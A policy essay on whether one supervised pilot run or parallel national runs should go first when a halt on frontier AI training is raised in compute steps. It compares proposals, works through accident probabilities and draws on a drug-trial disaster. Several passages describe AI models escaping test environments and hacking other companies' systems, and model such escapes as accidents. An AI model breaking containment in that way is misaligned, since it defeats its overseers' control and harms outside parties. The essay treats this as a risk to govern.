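# One Supervised Pilot Run or Parallel National Runs: Who Should Train First at Each New Compute Level

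## The choice that arises when halted AI training resumes

The most capable AI systems come from training runs that occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree internationally to halt the largest runs until safety research has caught up. The parties could end such a halt gradually, raising the permitted size of a run in steps and testing what each step produces before taking another. At each step, they would have to decide whether one internationally supervised run goes first while everyone else waits for its result, or every licensed developer may move to the larger size on the same date.

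### Training runs, weights and FLOP

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that a fairly short program uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights, which start out random. The program predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks.

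Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that engineers cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and cannot adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers therefore learn what a model can do and how it behaves mainly by training and testing it. Smaller models give some warning, but a model of an untried size must exist before anyone can examine it properly, so going first carries its own risk. Copying a model is far easier than training one, because anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without paying for the training run.

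The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform during training (one FLOP is one operation). A common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token the computers spend about two operations per weight on the prediction and about four more on working out how each weight should change. A model with 2 trillion weights, trained on 83 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8.3 × 10^13), or about 10^27 FLOP.

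Suppose that an H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre chip, sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would then take about 290 days on 100,000 of these chips, and roughly five thousand years on sixteen. Newer chips shorten these times, but a run of this size is still an industrial project that needs a building, a power supply and many suppliers, so inspectors have some hope of finding it.

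That is one reason proposals for limiting AI so often limit training size. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and a regulator can estimate the size of a run before it starts, when there is no model yet to test.

Still, limiting training compute is only a rough way to limit capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same amount of computing, so the capability that goes with a given number of FLOP rises over time, and quickly, according to Scher and colleagues. If a year of such improvements cut the computing needed for the same result to a third, a run of 10^27 FLOP would match what 3 × 10^27 achieved a year earlier, and the world would have moved to more capable AI without anyone voting on it. Nobody knows, either, at what size of training run particularly dangerous abilities appear. A ceiling in FLOP is best seen as a stand-in for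 a ceiling on capability, which is much harder to write into a treaty.

### What a halt and a stepped resumption would look like

A halt here means a ceiling on new training, and people could go on using existing models. One detailed example is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. It also restricts some research, because better methods could let developers get round a limit on size. It would ban clusters larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The United States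 and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement, and other states could join them.

The ceiling in that draft is low. Two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are already above it, having taken about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP according to the draft. But the parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, and raising them would be enough to resume training.

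A public statement of October 2025, which gathered more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Those conditions suit a single decision to end a ban, but a stepped resumption divides that decision into smaller ones. The parties set a compute level, which is the largest training run the agreement allows at a given time, and study the models that developers build at that level. If the results satisfy them, they take a step, which is the move to the next level. The evaluation and the decision together form a gate.

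The parties will often have to decide who trains first. If they began at 10^24 FLOP and tripled the compute ceiling each time, they would need seven steps to pass 10^27. The same states and companies would therefore be repeatedly subject to any rule about who goes first, and they would remember who had gained from it last time.

### Five developers and one step

Suppose that five developers, each a company or state laboratory, are licensed under such an agreement to train at the current compute level of up to 10^27 FLOP. Developers A and B work in one state, C and D in a second, and E in a third. Their existing models have given no cause for alarm, and the parties are now considering a step to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of that size would take 300,000 H100s about 290 days.

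Does one go first, or do all five?

If one goes first, the arrangement is a single pilot. A run under international supervision reaches 3 × 10^27 FLOP, evaluators examine the model, and the others may follow only if it passes. The pilot could belong to one of the five or to a body owned jointly by several states. If all five go, the arrangement is a parallel step. The ceiling rises for everyone on the same date, and five models of the new size may be in training at about the same time. The figures are illustrative and are not a forecast of where a real ceiling would be.

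Four tests help to compare a single supervised pilot run with parallel national runs. Safety concerns the chance that a run at the new level leads to grave harm. This includes whether developers race or wait, because a cautious rule that drives them to cheat may leave everyone worse off. Fairness concerns how the arrangement divides benefits, burdens and influence among states, including the many that have no licensed developer. Concentration of power concerns what the holder of the only model at the new level could do with it, to rivals or to the public, before anyone else catches up. Verification concerns what inspectors would have to observe to know that everyone was following the rule, and whether they could observe it.

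The tests can conflict even in this small example. A single run produces one untested model instead of five, but for some months only one body has the most powerful AI system in the world.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI training has not been halted, and no government has scheduled a halt. During 2026, a fair number of governments and people inside the leading companies have begun to talk openly about building the means to slow down.

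On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text and counted 1,224 signers, with endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and found that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

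The meaning of "pacing" remains open. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional reading, in which a company that crosses a defined threshold in automating its own AI research would face incentives to shift resources into safety work or into spreading existing capabilities. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come closer to the situation in the example in *How to pace the US frontier*. Their simplest option is a temporary compulsory pause on improving frontier models, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to run their existing models. They regard the pause as a stopgap until there are measures in place that let training resume.

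Governments have also acted, mostly towards shared testing. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use the year to agree what it calls a Manchester Compact. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, briefed the prime minister at the same time. The institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).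 This is a problem for any plan with gates, whatever order the runs come in, because a gate can be no more reliable than the tests it depends on.

Three weeks earlier, on 9 November, a group of states and companies signed the Paris Call. The text on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and commits developers to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. Canada's government first listed six states and ten companies and said others could still join, according to Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's list has nine states, including the United Kingdom and Japan. Neither list includes the United States or China. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026)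 reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the same summit, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. In the five-developer example, states like Barbados would have no licensed developer but would live with the consequences of the step. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica noted in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to pursue the proposal.

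The larger obstacle is getting the support of the United States and China, the two states that matter most. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the British effort needs both. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The two governments do have a narrower channel in their bilateral dialogue on AI, and IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

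In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of advanced models, with a window of 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In early August the leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, which the administration has chosen not to publish, Fortune (2026) reported. How voluntary the reviews are is disputed. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that they amount to licensing, and Nolan describes how export controls had earlier forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

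The American system checks models before release, but the question of who should train first at a new compute level arises before training. One of the OpenAI models in the July break-out was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. A rule about who may train at a new compute level applies earlier, while the model is still on the developer's own machines.

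The British, French and UN initiatives could all help with a stepped resumption, because they aim to establish common tests, incident reports and independent evaluators, all of which are needed to decide whether training can move to the next compute level. But none of them caps training compute, so none has needed a rule for who trains first when the cap is raised.

### One project or many, and one run or many

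The research literature mostly debates whether the world should have one AI project or many, and seldom addresses who should train first at each new compute level. For instance, Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the main strategies as an alternative to a halt, alongside licensing and racing ahead. In the five-developer example, something like a joint project would follow a halt and cover one step at a time, while four or five other developers would still be operating.

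Arguments about whether the world should have one AI project or several do not carry over unchanged to a temporary pilot. A sole project might dominate everyone else permanently. A pilot that must let others follow after six months is less of a threat, provided that it actually does so and that six months is too short to make its lead permanent. The case for a single project is also weaker here, because a pilot, unlike a merger of all the world's developers, leaves competitors in place with their staff, their chips and a strong interest in being ready to train as soon as they are allowed.

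## The arrangements defined and told apart

Four things distinguish a single pilot from a parallel step, and both from similar arrangements: who trains at the new compute level, who holds the resulting model's weights, what the other developers learn from the run, and when they may train at that level themselves.

### The single pilot

The operator of a single pilot may be one of the licensed developers, but it will often be a consortium, a body that several states own or govern. A consortium either carries out the run itself or pays a company to do it. If developer A in the five-developer example operates the pilot, B, C, D and E are followers. During the exclusive window, which lasts until the pilot has passed its gate, followers may not train at 3 × 10^27 FLOP or hold a model of that size.

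The parties make two decisions. They first decide whether the pilot may start, and at that point they can study only models of the old size. Months later, they decide whether the followers may start. The purpose of the pilot is to give them a model of the new size to test before that second decision.

The operator keeps the weights during the exclusive window. Who gets them afterwards is a separate choice, and it has a large effect on how long the operator stays ahead. Suppose the pilot takes 290 days and the evaluation another 60, so the followers may start on day 350. If they have as many chips as the pilot had, they finish on day 640, and the operator will have had the only finished model of the new size for 350 days. With twice as many chips, they would finish on day 495, cutting that period to 205 days. If the parties instead gave the followers the approved weights on day 350, the operator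 would have the only finished model for just the 60 days of evaluation.

Followers may learn anything from a bare verdict to everything the operator knows, including the training methods, the test results and what went wrong. They also have a less official route if the operator lets the public use the model. They can train smaller models on its answers, a technique known as distillation, and gain some of its abilities without any run at the new level.

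Before the pilot starts, the parties need to agree on when the others may follow, because afterwards the operator would lose an advantage by letting them in. A gate also needs a deadline for the decision. Without one, a party that prefers a long exclusive window can get it by prolonging the evaluation.

### The parallel step

In a parallel step, all five developers get permission on the same date. Each keeps its own weights, and none has to wait for another's result. The arrangement doesn't specify what they share with one another, so they might report only to inspectors or publish everything.

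Parallel runs still have a gate, but only one, before anyone has trained at the new level. The parties use models trained at 10^27 FLOP to judge whether training at 3 × 10^27 is acceptable. If one of the five new models then turns out to be dangerous, the parties can order the other four developers to stop, but those runs may be nearly finished.

Who trains and when others may follow determine which arrangement the parties have. Who holds the weights and how much is disclosed can vary within either arrangement. For example, a step is parallel whether the parties publish everything or keep everything secret, though the two versions would feel very different to live under.

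### Monopolies and national projects

A permanent monopoly can start out looking the same as a single pilot, since in both one body trains while everyone else waits. Under a monopoly the others never get to follow, but on the first day an observer could learn this only by reading the agreement.

If a pilot fails its gate, the followers stay out, possibly for years, but the pilot does not become a monopoly as long as the operator stops there too. Nobody is pulling ahead through training, and the parties have learned that they should not take this step yet. The pilot does become a monopoly if the operator goes on to 9 × 10^27 FLOP while the others are still waiting at 10^27. Because an arrangement could be called a pilot at every step and still be a monopoly in this way, the definition of a single pilot must also bar the operator from starting a run at the next level until the followers have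 permission to train at this one.

A national project under foreign inspection is also easy to mistake for a single pilot. Suppose developer A trains at the new level in its own state, and inspectors from the other states count the chips and check that the run stays under 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A's government still decides when to start, whether to stop and what to do with the model. Nuclear inspection works roughly like this. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they have no say over when it switches on a new reactor.

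A run counts as internationally supervised here only if states other than the host can halt it and share in the decision at the gate, and the operator is not free to use the model for its own purposes during the exclusive window. If A's government can use the weights for its own cyber operations during the tests, the followers are holding back their own runs while a competitor benefits.

### Races and uneven starts

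Developers in a parallel step may still hurry to finish first, because they compete for customers and prestige. But they share a ceiling, so until the parties agree on another step, a developer can respond to a rival's progress only with better methods or a faster start. In an unregulated race, it could also train a larger model without anyone's permission.

Developers under a common ceiling can reach it at different times. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models will stay around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap could be much wider in the five-developer example. If developer A has 300,000 H100s and E has 60,000, A finishes in 290 days, while E takes 1,450 days, or about four years, and effectively has no model despite having the same permission as A.

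This is still a parallel step, because the definition depends on when runs are permitted, not on when they reach the new level. But A then does much of what a pilot does, since it produces the first model of the new size and finds out what such a model is like. Unlike a pilot, A's run has no international supervision, and nobody has to wait for its results. A parallel step usually has a first run too, but nobody has chosen which run it will be.

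If the parties set the ceiling on capability instead of FLOP, a developer may have to train a model to find out whether the run was legal. Whoever trains first is then also testing where the limit lies.

### Three hard cases

A consortium of several states might pay one American company to carry out the pilot. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of building a computing cluster at around ten times the cost of a frontier training run on it, so a consortium that wants a single run has a good financial reason to hire a company that already owns one.

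By definition this is a single pilot, as long as the consortium controls the weights and the gate. But the contractor is probably also one of the licensed developers. Its engineers will learn from the run which data worked, which settings failed and how to keep 300,000 chips busy, and no contract can make them forget it. When the exclusive window closes, the company will start its own run with a large advantage over the other four. The consortium could reduce that advantage by giving the same knowledge to all the followers, or by keeping the pilot's staff away from the company's later runs. If it does neither, the run still meets the definition of a single pilot, but it is a bad deal for the followers. And if the American government could seize the data centre and carry on alone, the pilot would in practice be an American project in which the other members took part without real control.

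A run spread over data centres in several states is still one run if all the sites are training the same model. Typically each site would work through its own share of the data, and the sites would regularly combine their changes to the weights. The parties must add up the FLOP across all the sites. Otherwise a developer could divide a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP among three countries and declare three runs of 10^27, each legal at the old level.

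Spreading the run changes who holds the weights. If every site works on the whole model, every host government has a complete copy within reach. If each site holds only a part, no host can use the model alone, but the sites must exchange far more data during training, which is hard over long distances.

A run shared by several states is a pilot only if a rule makes other developers wait for it. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes how "bridge powers", meaning capable states other than the United States and China, could pool their computing to produce frontier models. By its account, they would need much more investment to keep up with a moving frontier, so other developers evidently keep training. Without a rule making the others wait, such a coalition would be one more licensed developer under a stepped agreement.

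A consortium with two competing companies is harder to classify. Outsiders wait, as they would for a single pilot, but two models of an untried size are in training, perhaps with different data and different mistakes, and the two teams may rush to beat each other. Because a single pilot means one run, however many states own the consortium, this arrangement is a small parallel step inside an exclusive window. If the companies compete only with runs at the old level, and the consortium lets only the winner train at the new one, the arrangement is a single pilot.

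### Where the published proposals fall

Most published proposals concern whole projects rather than single steps, so sorting them by the four questions takes some interpretation. None of them is a single pilot in the strict sense.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the plainest monopoly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI system that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing, and its member states would ban all other training above that limit. It would begin with models around the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to match existing capabilities with designs that it can prove safe. It would slowly build more capable models only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a scientific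 breakthrough.

Training inside MAGIC would work much like a stepped resumption with gates, but nobody outside it would move up to higher compute levels. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold for everyone else as better algorithms made a given amount of computing more dangerous. They would also have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member states, because a method for getting more out of a small model might be applied to a large one. Member states would share in the benefits, at first mostly scientific results, but would not do their own training above the threshold. One variant replaces the single site with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If several of them trained at the largest size at once, MAGIC would still have a monopoly, but there would no longer be a single run.

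Other proposals set similar thresholds at different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one by Tolga Bilge in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may go above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 250 times the lower limit. In another, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, a joint laboratory works above a level of "tolerable" risk, and development above a level of "unacceptable" risk has to wait for adequate safety measures.

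A zone of this kind determines where each developer may train, but not the order in which they do so. It could become a pilot if the parties later raised the lower line to a size that the joint laboratory had already tried. But the revisions envisaged in these proposals would mainly lower the lines to account for better algorithms.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors, probably belongs close to MAGIC, which Miotti also helped write. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then to build a stable system of international oversight, and finally to lay the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control. It includes an international laboratory called GUARD. One reader described the core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, which would make GUARD a monopoly rather than a pilot. The plan's summary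 contains no rule for letting other developers follow.

The proposal closest to a single pilot is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note he presents as work in progress. A group of mostly democratic states, with the United States holding the most votes, would contract one or more companies to develop AGI. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In the five-developer example, that would put it one or two steps ahead of the others. It would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and divide them among the founding members so that no state could use them alone.

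The note's proposal and the draft treaty in its appendix differ on whether others may follow. Under the proposal, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty lets members train above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approves and they accept oversight to check that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation could also change the threshold over time.

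Under the looser version, others may build models, but no date or test would entitle them to train at the project's level, and their models must lack the ability that would most help them catch up. MacAskill wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. The treaty is interim, and permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. This limits the monopoly, but the deadline is distant compared with those in an agreement whose steps take a year or two each. To turn the proposal into a series of single pilots, the parties would have to add a gate after each run and a right for members to follow once the model passed.

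The clearest parallel design is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and companies in several countries then scale up slowly together. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on training in data centres that both governments can monitor. They work under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause, with AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend roughly a decade on making more powerful AI safe.

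Plan A goes further than a parallel step has to, because it is also meant to close the gaps between developers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sites that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. In principle, this would help a slow developer like E at least avoid repeating A's mistakes, but E would still be 240,000 chips short.

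The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend in their review, also treats developers alike. Every model above a compute threshold would undergo audits, including tests by public AI safety institutes at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty explicitly makes no exemption for an international research institute, so a consortium would face the same audits as a company and would have neither a right nor a duty to train first.

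| Proposal | Who trains at the new level | Who holds the weights | What the others learn | When the others may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | MAGIC alone | MAGIC, in a secure facility | Research that MAGIC has vetted | Never |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | One or more companies under contract | Founding members, in encrypted parts | What the members decide to release | With the organisation's approval, at no set date |
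| Plan A (2026) | Existing companies in several countries | Each company, in monitored data centres | Architectures, training methods and safety techniques | No waiting: the ceiling rises for all at once |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Any developer that satisfies the auditors | Each developer | Audit findings go to the safety institutes | No order of runs |

### Proposals that leave the order open

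The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, like many other proposals, does not specify who goes first. Plan A fixes when the ceiling rises, but under that ceiling any company may be the first to train a model of the new kind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, objects that it goes into great detail on making the use of computing visible to governments but contains no decision procedures. This is a serious gap for a stepped resumption, because somebody has to decide whether the ceiling moves if Washington thinks the last round of models was safe and Beijing does not.

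If an agreement does not specify the order of runs, its legal form will tend to determine it. Finke, who studies how an agreement to limit AI might end, would raise the compute limit each time the parties meet a condition. If the same limit applies to every signatory, raising it allows them all to train at the new level in parallel, unless a rule sets an order.

Case-by-case approval instead leaves the choice between a pilot and a parallel step to whoever controls the approvals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and finds that four, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, require an authority to approve training runs in advance. Without any change to the treaty, the authority could create a single pilot by approving one application at the new level and holding the rest until the results came in. It could also approve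 all five at once. States that sign such an agreement might not learn which arrangement they had agreed to until the first application arrived.

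## How many runs should meet an unknown danger at once

The main safety argument for a single pilot has three premises. A model trained at a new compute level may have a hidden danger that smaller models did not. One run exposes the world to that danger less than five runs do. If that one run goes badly, the other four can be stopped.

A new compute level may hide a danger, since nobody can test a model of that size before the step. Hausenloy and colleagues note that AI models often have unexpected abilities, some of which are discovered only after millions of people have used the models. Another reason for doubt, according to Finke, is that companies with money at stake will work hard to meet whatever condition raises the limit, whether or not this serves the condition's purpose.

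The other two premises need some arithmetic. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones, but they help show which features of a pilot make it safer. An accident here means a run that leads to grave harm, for instance because the model escapes its developer's control during training or testing.

### Dangers that belong to one run

A run-specific hazard comes from one developer's data, methods or mistakes. Suppose each of the five developers independently has a 2% chance of such an accident. The chance that all five runs avoid one is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%.

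Holding the runs one after another doesn't change the total risk if nobody learns from the earlier ones, because the same five runs take place, each with a 2% risk. One run seems safer than five partly because fewer runs carry less total risk. A permanent monopoly would cut the risk to 2% because the other four runs would never happen, but a pilot only postpones them.

Learning from the pilot can make later runs safer. If the pilot's operator explained its mistakes and near misses, and this cut each follower's risk from 2% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one accident would fall to 1 − 0.98 × 0.985^4, or 7.7%. Developers in a parallel step could warn one another too, so the main advantage of a pilot here is that the other developers get the lessons before their runs begin.

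### Dangers that every run shares

The case for a pilot rests mostly on common hazards, which come with the compute level itself and so threaten every run at that level. For example, models trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP might be the first that can escape the test environments all five developers use. Suppose the new level has a 0.1 probability of having such a hazard. If it does, each run has a 0.5 chance of an accident, again independently. If it doesn't, there are no accidents.

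If all five developers take the step in parallel and the hazard exists, the probability that they all avoid an accident is 0.5^5, or about 0.031, so the probability of at least one accident is 0.969. Multiplying by the 0.1 chance that the hazard exists gives an overall probability of 9.7%. The expected number of accidents, meaning the average over many repetitions, is 0.1 × 5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The 9.7% for a common hazard is almost the same as the 9.6% for run-specific hazards, but a common hazard tends to cause accidents at several developers at about the same time, when the world is least able to deal with them all. With run-specific hazards, the expected number of accidents is only 0.1, because when one happens it is usually the only one.

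Now let a pilot go first, and suppose that only an accident would warn the others. There are two ways for things to go wrong:

- The hazard exists and the pilot has an accident. The probability is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The four followers never start.
- The hazard exists and the pilot gets lucky. The probability is again 0.05. The parties see a clean result and let the followers train, and at least one of the four has an accident with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or 0.9375. This adds 0.05 × 0.9375, or about 0.047.

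The total is 9.7%, the same as for five parallel runs. If the hazard exists, the world avoids an accident only if all five runs are lucky. Changing their order doesn't make that more likely, just as tossing one of five coins first doesn't make all five more likely to land heads.

The expected number of accidents does fall, from 0.25 to 0.15. The pilot contributes 0.05, and the followers, who train only if the pilot was lucky, contribute 0.05 × 4 × 0.5, or 0.10. So a pilot whose only warning is its own accident can prevent later accidents, but not the first.

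The value of having 40% fewer accidents depends on how bad an accident is. The reduction is a real gain if an accident means a wave of cyberattacks that does great damage but eventually ends. But if a single accident could be irreparable, the number of accidents hardly matters, and sending one run ahead achieves nothing by itself.

A parallel step can also provide some of this gain when developers have unequal numbers of chips. If developer A finishes years before developer E, the parties can still stop E's run after an accident at A, provided they have the power to order a halt. The figure of 0.25 is based on the assumption that all five runs come too close together for such a halt.

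### What tests and containment add

A pilot lowers the chance of a first accident only if it does something besides going first. One possibility is that evaluators find the danger in a model that has not yet done any harm. Suppose their tests reveal a common hazard 80% of the time when it exists and the pilot has finished without an accident. The followers then run into it only in the remaining 20% of those cases. The chance of at least one accident becomes

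0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9375 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

Better containment is the other possibility. The operator could train the pilot on hardware with no connection to the internet and have staff ready to shut it down at any hour. Suppose this halves the pilot's own accident risk, from 0.5 to 0.25 if the hazard exists. The pilot then has an accident with probability 0.025 and comes through despite the hazard with probability 0.075. With the same tests as before, the total is

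0.025 + 0.075 × 0.2 × 0.9375 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

| Arrangement, facing a common hazard | Chance of at least one accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Five parallel runs | 9.7% | 0.25 |
| Pilot, with an accident as the only warning | 9.7% | 0.15 |
| Pilot with better containment but no useful tests | 9.5% | 0.175 |
| Pilot with tests that find the hazard 80% of the time | 5.9% | 0.07 |
| Pilot with both | 3.9% | 0.055 |

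In the middle row, strong containment without useful tests barely changes the chance of an accident, and it gives a higher expected number of accidents than a pilot with ordinary containment. Without useful tests, only an accident in the pilot could have stopped the followers, and containment makes that accident less likely. A consortium with excellent containment and poor tests would mostly pass a hidden danger on to four developers who lack that containment.

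Anyone who prefers other numbers can put them into the general formula. Let p be the chance that the hazard exists, a the accident risk of an ordinary run if it does, c the pilot's accident risk, d the chance that tests find the hazard after an accident-free pilot, and n the number of runs including the pilot. The chance of at least one accident is

p × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − a)^(n−1))].

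If the pilot is no safer than the others (c = a) and the tests find nothing (d = 0), this reduces to p × [1 − (1 − a)^n], the result for parallel runs.

The formula also shows that pilots work best against dangers that leave people time to notice them. If a common hazard causes an accident in 90% of runs, five parallel runs have a 10% chance of at least one accident. An ordinary pilot with the 80% tests lowers that only to 9.2%, because the pilot itself will probably have the accident. If the hazard causes an accident in just 5% of runs, the same pilot cuts the chance from 2.3% to 0.9%.

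All this assumes that accidents happen before the tests are finished. The July break-out at OpenAI showed that some dangers do come that early. If a model were dangerous only after release, five developers could train in parallel, test their models, and hold back all five if any test found a problem. Testing before release would then provide most of the protection, and the order of the training runs would matter much less.

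The parties could also require better containment from everyone. If all five parallel runs had the pilot's lower risk of 0.25, the chance of at least one accident would be 7.6% instead of 9.7%. A pilot still has a practical advantage, since it is easier to find enough good security staff and inspectors for one site than for five.

Containment and testing can conflict. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. Evaluators who isolate the pilot's model may never see those abilities. To get closer to 80%, they may have to give the model more realistic tasks and more contact with outside systems, which raises the risk that containment was supposed to lower.

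### Six volunteers in one hour

Drug researchers face a similar choice when they first give a new substance to people. On 13 March 2006, a contract research firm in London began the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the volunteers in intensive care, describe what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial*. Eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, two after prolonged organ support.

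At that pace, the staff had given nearly every dose before the first man could have felt anything. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, writes that the first volunteer was already reacting when the sixth received the drug. Suntharalingam and colleagues' timings make this just possible, but a few minutes' warning would have been little use anyway.

The planners had been much more careful about raising the dose. Their plan had four dose levels and required at least 14 days of observation and a safety board's approval before each increase, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Within each level, however, everyone was to receive the drug on the same day. An agreement on AI could repeat this mistake by requiring strict checks between compute levels but letting all five developers train at the same time within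 each level.

The working party concluded that assessing safety did not require treating six people at once. It recommended a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person receives the drug. With an interval of one day, the six doses would have taken five days instead of an hour. A pilot for AI training delays the other runs far longer, by 350 days in the earlier example.

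The length of the interval matters too. In monkeys given TGN1412, two immune signalling proteins peaked after about two hours, but another took 24. The planners of the human trial scheduled blood samples for one and four hours after the dose and had an outside laboratory analyse them, so the doctors did not have the results when the men fell ill. Evaluators of an AI pilot could likewise end the exclusive window before a slow danger appeared or anyone had read the test results.

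A British expert group soon recommended giving the first dose in such trials to only one person, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. European guidance followed in 2007, and regulators revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), one person should normally receive the drug first at every new dose level. Staff observe that person for an adequate time and review all the data before treating anyone else, and they stop if the results meet criteria set in advance. Researchers may depart from this with a scientific justification. The agency also wants intensive care nearby and preferably a single site for the whole trial.

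The guideline therefore asks for warning signs and containment as well as a safer order. In London, dosing the men one at a time would have kept five of the six out of intensive care, but not the first. That is a large gain in a drug trial, where a bad reaction harms only the person who took the drug. An AI accident may harm people who had nothing to do with the run, so cutting five accidents to one helps less if the first can do most of the damage.

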